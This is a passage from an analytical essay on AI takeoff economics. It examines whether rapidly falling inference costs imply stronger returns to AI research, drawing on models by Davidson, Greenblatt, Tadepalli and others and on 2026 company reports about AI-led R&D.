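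In Davidson's model, runtime efficiency could still help indirectly by reducing the amount of training needed. An AI that thinks for longer can make up for less training, and cheaper inference makes this trade-off more attractive. Davidson mentions an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best improved performance on mathematics problems as much as making the model 30 times larger. He suggests that a training run 10 times too small might be enough if the model got 100 times the thinking time. Including this trade-off brought his forecast for full automation forward by about five years.

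The model has separate compute requirements for training and running AI, but a single software term lowers both. When that term doubles, algorithms use each physical FLOP twice as well for both purposes. The model therefore can't represent runtime efficiency improving faster than training efficiency, or improving by only the square root of the training gain. Davidson later listed runtime improvements separately from pretraining algorithms in his *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*.

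The 2023 model's returns to research were close to the newer median, with each doubling of cumulative spending on software research producing about 1.25 doublings of software. But its assumed rates of progress now look much too slow. Davidson deliberately used a conservative doubling time of two and a half years for software, or 1.3x a year. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which updates the model with newer data, has effective compute growing about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in the original.

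### Greenblatt's conversion

Greenblatt guessed that if researchers worked on running costs instead of training, the effort needed to double training efficiency could cut the cost of running an existing level of capability by a factor of 2.4 (2^1.25). He reasoned that reducing the cost of something AI can already do is usually somewhat easier than improving the frontier.

He then converted cheaper running into research labour:

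**gain in labour = (cost reduction)^0.7 × (gain in speed)^0.3 × (gain in output per token)**

The exponent of 0.7 allows for duplicated effort among parallel workers. A smaller model also runs faster because it has fewer layers, and its speed rises by roughly the cube root of the reduction in cost. When costs fall 2.4x, the lower cost contributes a factor of 1.83 and the higher speed a factor of 1.09, which multiply to 2.0 if output per token doesn't change. The effort that would have doubled training efficiency therefore doubles research labour. Greenblatt raised this to 2.1x because researchers could also work on speed or output per token when those were easier to improve.

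He thought the close match between the two was a coincidence and was unsure about the 1.25. He considered anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible, where 0.5 corresponds to the square-root rule. Over that range, the gain in labour would be between 1.3x and 3x. So his approach has the same uncertainty as the efficiency-only estimate, but it shows exactly where that uncertainty enters.

| Model | Assumed value of a 2x gain in training efficiency |
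|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | 2x more compute for running AI, and 2x more effective training compute |
| Eth and Davidson | About 2x runtime efficiency, since both rates are similar |
| Davidson and Houlden, efficiency only | 1.4x to 2x more copies |
| Davidson and Houlden, with capability | As useful as 4x more copies |
| Greenblatt | Same effort could yield 2.1x more research labour |

Only the last row's figure already includes a deduction for duplicated effort, so it is not directly comparable with a number of copies. But the main disagreement is about capability. Greenblatt thought cheaper and faster AI might be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, while Davidson replied that including smarter AI makes a big difference.

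### Gains that wait for a training run

In these conversions, a training gain counts as soon as researchers find it. But a better training method doesn't improve the AI systems in use until the company trains a new model with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much this delay matters. Davidson, who wrote it, estimates that a training run for a leading model takes about three months.

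A company can shorten its training runs by using part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner instead of training a better model. Suppose software must double five times before the pace of research doubles. To keep up, training must also take half as long, which takes one more doubling. The pace of the whole cycle therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is greater when progress accelerates quickly. If one doubling of software doubled the pace of research, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two. At the median r of 1.2, retraining would raise the number only from 20 to 21.

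The delay is longer if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have had time to shorten their training runs. Davidson used two spreadsheets to calculate how long software would take to become infinite in this case. In the version with retraining, the company splits its compute evenly between continuous training and research.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
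|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. Some of the increase occurs because retraining uses compute that the version without it spends on research. Davidson concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent one. Davidson and Houlden also added retraining to their later model, where it barely changed the results, partly because companies can lengthen their training runs again when progress slows.

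In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that acceleration would probably stop once developers can no longer shorten the time between one generation of AI and the next. That makes the spreadsheets' growth towards infinity somewhat less likely.

A company can apply many runtime improvements to a model it already has, without waiting to retrain it. Forethought therefore models quantization, better prompting and better tool use with the spreadsheet that leaves out retraining. Caching and faster serving software don't require retraining either. The extra copies of the model that these improvements let the company run can start looking for the next improvement as soon as the new software is in place.

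Other runtime gains take some training but not a full run. DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model by training it on about 6% as many tokens as it had used for pretraining. Distillation needs a finished teacher model, but training a small student model can take much less time than training the teacher did.

The largest savings in inference may be among the slowest to achieve. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the software saving seems to have come from models that use fewer parameters per token, and a company usually has to train a new model to get one. Overtraining a smaller model also makes inference cheaper, but it lengthens training. At the limit Villalobos and Atkinson estimated, a training run on a fixed number of chips would take 16 times as long. A company that needed a new generation of AI researchers every few weeks could not wait that long, and would have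 to accept models that cost more to run.

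## Does the faster runtime trend imply stronger feedback?

A rapid fall in the cost of inference seems to point to a high r, the returns to research effort. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for long enough,

**r = ln(yearly gain in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research effort)**

If effort grows at the same rate, a 10x yearly gain implies an r 2.1 times as high as a 3x gain (ln 10 / ln 3), and a 40x gain implies one 3.4 times as high. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.36x a year since late 2022. At that rate, r would be 1.3 for a 3x gain, 2.7 for 10x and 4.3 for 40x. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40x a year, and an r of 4.3 would be far above the threshold of 1 for a software intelligence explosion.

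### The gain and the effort behind it

The 40x figure measures a fall in price, which came partly from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Neither would help a company that has to improve its software on a fixed stock of chips. The table divides several rates from earlier sections by the same growth in staff.

| Yearly gain | Rate | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token, GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond | 40x | 4.3 |
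| Cost per question (Roodman) | 13x | 3.0 |
| Software only, chips improving 1.3x a year | 3.5x | 1.5 |
| Software only, chips improving 1.43x | 3.2x | 1.4 |
| Software only, chips improving 1.91x | 2.4x | 1.0 |
| Software only, chips improving 2.6x | 1.7x | 0.6 |

Most of the runtime trend's apparent advantage disappears once hardware and margins are excluded. The rest depends on the estimate for chips, which alone can move r across the threshold.

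Tadepalli gives the 3.2x figure half the weight and divides the other half among three estimates of training efficiency: the 2024 estimate for language models, the nine-month doubling time for image classifiers, and the scale-independent part of the gain in language models, about 1.09x a year. The weighted average is 2.5x a year, which gives an r of 1.07 with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Dropping the 1.09x figure and splitting its weight between the other two training estimates would raise r to about 1.24. None of the three training estimates measures runtime efficiency, so the average combines different quantities.

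Staff numbers are also a poor measure of the effort behind runtime gains. They include everyone at the company, and no company publishes how many people work on serving software, quantization or small models. That work began from a small base, and effort that starts small can grow very fast. In this example, all the numbers are invented:

| | Training research | Runtime research |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the start | 1,000 | 20 |
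| Growth in researchers per year | 2x | 6x |
| Gain in efficiency per year | 3x | 10x |
| Implied r | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Runtime efficiency improves much faster than training efficiency here, but its r is lower. If the number of runtime researchers later only doubled each year, an r of 1.3 would eventually give gains of about 2.4x a year, slower than in training.

A broader measure of effort would probably lower r further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include researchers, compute for experiments, and inference compute used in research, and weight the growth of each by its share of spending. They found no data on spending for research inference, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If coding agents do useful research, effort has recently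 grown faster than the number of staff. Tadepalli's highest figure for effort growth, which adds compute for experiments, is 3.2x a year and would reduce his r from 1.07 to 0.8.

As with Stockfish, dividing one growth rate by the other overstates r if efficiency gains are slowing and understates it if they are accelerating. The price data for language models cover too few years to show the size or even the direction of the error.

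### Counting one improvement twice

Multiplying a 3x annual training gain by a 3x annual runtime gain overstates software progress at 9x a year, because the two gains overlap. The training gain already makes a model of fixed capability 1.7x to 3x cheaper to run. Techniques specific to runtime contribute only the remaining 1x to 1.7x, so the combined gain is between 3x and 5.2x a year. With the same growth in staff, r is then between 1.3 and 1.9, down from the 2.6 implied by a 9x gain.

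Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by treating training efficiency and runtime efficiency as separate stocks, each of which can speed up research on the other. If neither can sustain acceleration alone, the two together do so when

**(1 − a) × (1 − b) < c × d**

Let a be the percentage by which training research speeds up when training efficiency rises 1%, and b the same for runtime research and runtime efficiency. The cross-effects are c, from training efficiency to runtime research, and d, from runtime efficiency to training research. Suppose, using invented values, that a and b are both 0.8 and c and d are both 0.25. Then (1 − a)(1 − b) is 0.04 and cd is 0.0625, so progress accelerates, even though neither kind of research would accelerate on its own. If d were only 0.1, cd would be 0.025 and progress would slow.

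The condition does not include the speed of past progress. Inference could get 40x cheaper every year, and the extra AI labour would still add little to training research if d were close to zero.

Cunningham and colleagues think d may fall quickly as spending on inference grows. They cite an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. Cheaper inference would let the agent reach the same plateau for less money, but it would not raise the plateau. However, this was a single run on a narrow task, and a more capable agent might keep finding improvements for longer.

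### Cheap models and the best model

Cheaper inference at a fixed capability helps research only if models of that capability are good enough to do the work. As noted earlier, the cost of running the best model has risen 3x to 18x a year. A company that wanted to use its best model for every research task could run fewer copies each year on the same chips, no matter how much the cost of running last year's model had fallen.

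Much research is routine, however, and last year's best model may be able to write the code, run the experiments and check the logs. Suppose, for illustration, that such tasks take 80% of the compute a company spends on AI researchers, and the rest goes to work that needs the current best model. If the routine tasks become 10x cheaper, the total cost falls from 100 to 28, or about 3.6x. Even if they became free, it would fall only 5x. GPT-5.6 Luna's results partly support this argument. It matched GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's combined index of AI research skills at a small fraction of the price, but did worse on most of the individual tests.

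Tadepalli's model includes a similar limit. It divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and calculates a separate return to research for each kind of progress. Efficiency gains add AI labour on the automated tasks, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that need people. Faster inference alone eventually stops helping because the human tasks limit progress. Capability gains alone also fail because they spread the same compute over more tasks. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, and the lower one determines the long-run pace.

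His central estimate for capability is 3.45. He got it by combining the growth of time horizons (the length of tasks that AI can complete) with the distribution of task lengths in METR's test suite. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. With capability at 3.45, raising the efficiency return from 1.07 to 2 would matter a lot, but raising it from 3.45 to 4.3 would not matter in the long run.

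The capability return of 3.45 is fragile because his estimate of how common long tasks are relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of more than one hour would lower it to about 1.4. Even so, efficiency had the lower return in 80% of his simulations, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. So if the runtime trend really is faster, it would strengthen the feedback in this model, at least up to the limit that capability sets.

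The runtime trend might also slow if the chips were fixed, because part of it may come from distilling ever larger teacher models into small ones. On fixed chips, the teachers could improve only through better software. Training compute for leading models has grown about 4.5x a year and training efficiency 3x, so effective compute has grown about 13.5x a year. With fixed chips it would grow only 3x a year, which is about 42% of the former rate on a logarithmic scale. If small models improve in step with their teachers' effective compute, and this explains all of the 3.2x yearly software gain at runtime, runtime efficiency would then improve only about 1.6x a year. That is an extreme case, because gains from serving software, quantization and sparse attention don't need a larger teacher.

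Cheaper inference can also help produce better teachers, because it lowers the cost of reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that generating text takes half of a company's training compute. Making it 3x cheaper would then cut the total by a third, which is a 1.5x gain in training efficiency. Savings from serving software or lower precision can be included here without double counting, because they don't come from better pretraining. Treating inference and training efficiency as separate makes less sense as generating text becomes a larger share of training.

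### Can more researchers replace experiments?

All the calculations so far assume that more AI labour speeds up research. But AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and cheaper inference does not create more chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ. σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

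A standard formula for combining labour L with compute K is

**research input = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

The table shows how much research input rises if labour increases while compute for experiments stays the same:

| Increase in AI labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 1x | 2.0x | 10x | 30x |
| 1,000x | 1x | 2.0x | 32x | 266x |

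If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research input, but there is no such limit if σ is 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume. A faster runtime trend moves a company down the table more quickly, but this adds little research input in the first two columns.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during that time. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are substitutes. When they counted all research compute alike, Whitfill and Wu got a σ of 2.58, which would easily allow an intelligence explosion.

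However, the best models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments a company could run, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case where extra labour is useless without extra experiments. They lean towards this version but warn that the data are poor. For example, they applied OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research to training compute to every company and year.

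Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, doubted that spending choices reveal σ. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. Under the model, Anthropic should then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute, but he estimated that it spent only 0.28 times as much, a ninefold discrepancy. Whitfill replied that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would still leave a 3.6-fold discrepancy. Kwa suggested several possible causes, including pay in shares, limits on how fast a company can absorb new staff, and chips obtained through deals with investors. If he is right, both values of σ could be far off.

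Davidson objected to the conclusion more than to the data. He argued that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both inputs grow, an explosion remains possible even if σ is below 1. Kwa likewise thought experiments should need less compute as algorithms improve, particularly experiments that test small changes that work at any scale.

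Whitfill and Wu accepted this for research compute in general but not for experiments near the size of the best model. Better software reduces the compute those experiments need, but if a company uses the same savings to train a better model, the next experiments have to be proportionally larger. Davidson answered that a company could stop improving its best model for a while and use the savings to run more experiments at a fixed level of capability. This seems feasible for a time, but the company would miss improvements that appear only in more capable models.

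AI labour depends on runtime efficiency, while many experiments are small training runs and depend on training efficiency. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and experiments, is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. Then even if runtime efficiency improved 10x a year, the rate at which training experiments get cheaper would still limit research. A faster runtime trend strengthens the feedback most if σ is at least 1, or if more of the experiments consist of inference, as when researchers test ways of generating training data.

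### Gains that depend on larger training runs

In the Epoch AI essay that estimates software progress at 10x a year, Ho notes that using this figure instead of the usual 3x should raise estimates of r several-fold. The formula gives a factor of 2.1 if research effort is unchanged, and less if effort has also grown faster in recent years. Even so, Ho lowered his estimate of the chance of an explosion. Much of the measured gain may come from methods whose value grows with training compute, and models of takeoff count that growth as the result of researchers' work. He still sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

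Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme example:

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that they add nothing unless the company trains with more compute. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could therefore keep discovering better methods without being able to use them.

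They reply that researchers may have found methods that favour large training runs because training runs were growing. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for other methods, as many academics with little compute already do. Ho considers such discoveries possible but probably hard, since people would otherwise have made them already. Both arguments are speculative, because no leading AI company has yet gone long without an increase in compute. Ho's objection is weaker when applied to better data, and weaker still when applied to faster serving software, which runs a model that already exists.

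### Evidence from AI companies

By 2026, AI companies had begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's most widely quoted figure is the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads", which Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

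Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it. The result is the company's own estimate, by its own model, of who does the work, and it does not measure how much faster the work gets done. An AI system could lead a quarter of the tasks while the rest still limit the overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar case, in which people's capacity to review code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it.

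In an interview published in November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities and had helped it release models faster (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In this process, AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. More chips or more staff can also speed up releases, so faster releases are weak evidence about the strength of the feedback loop.

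Cunningham and colleagues tried to build a test from reports like these. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying effective training compute by 2.7 raises the score by about 6.5 points. If r is 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration when one extra point raises research productivity by at least 15% (1 / 6.5).

The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported that a recent Claude model made them about 4x as productive. Assuming Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them no benefit, that is a productivity gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The 4x figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4x to 2x, which would give only 2% to 4% per point.

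This result also depends on the disputed rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort both grow 3x a year. If efficiency grew 10x a year while effort still grew 3x, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The 9% would exceed that threshold, but the survey figures would not. They also expect the benefit of each point to grow as models become more useful for research.

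Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Its most extreme scenario, as The Decoder describes it, is full self-improvement at a pace limited only by compute. Runtime efficiency would then matter greatly, but so would how companies split compute between running AI researchers and running their experiments, and they rarely publish that split.

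Experiments inside a company could settle more than another price index would. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, possibly with AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. A company could also, at even lower cost, ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To isolate runtime efficiency, it could give otherwise identical teams of agents different token budgets, hold their compute for experiments fixed, and measure how much the extra tokens speed up research. Repeating the trial with an older, cheaper model would show how much of the work needs the best model.
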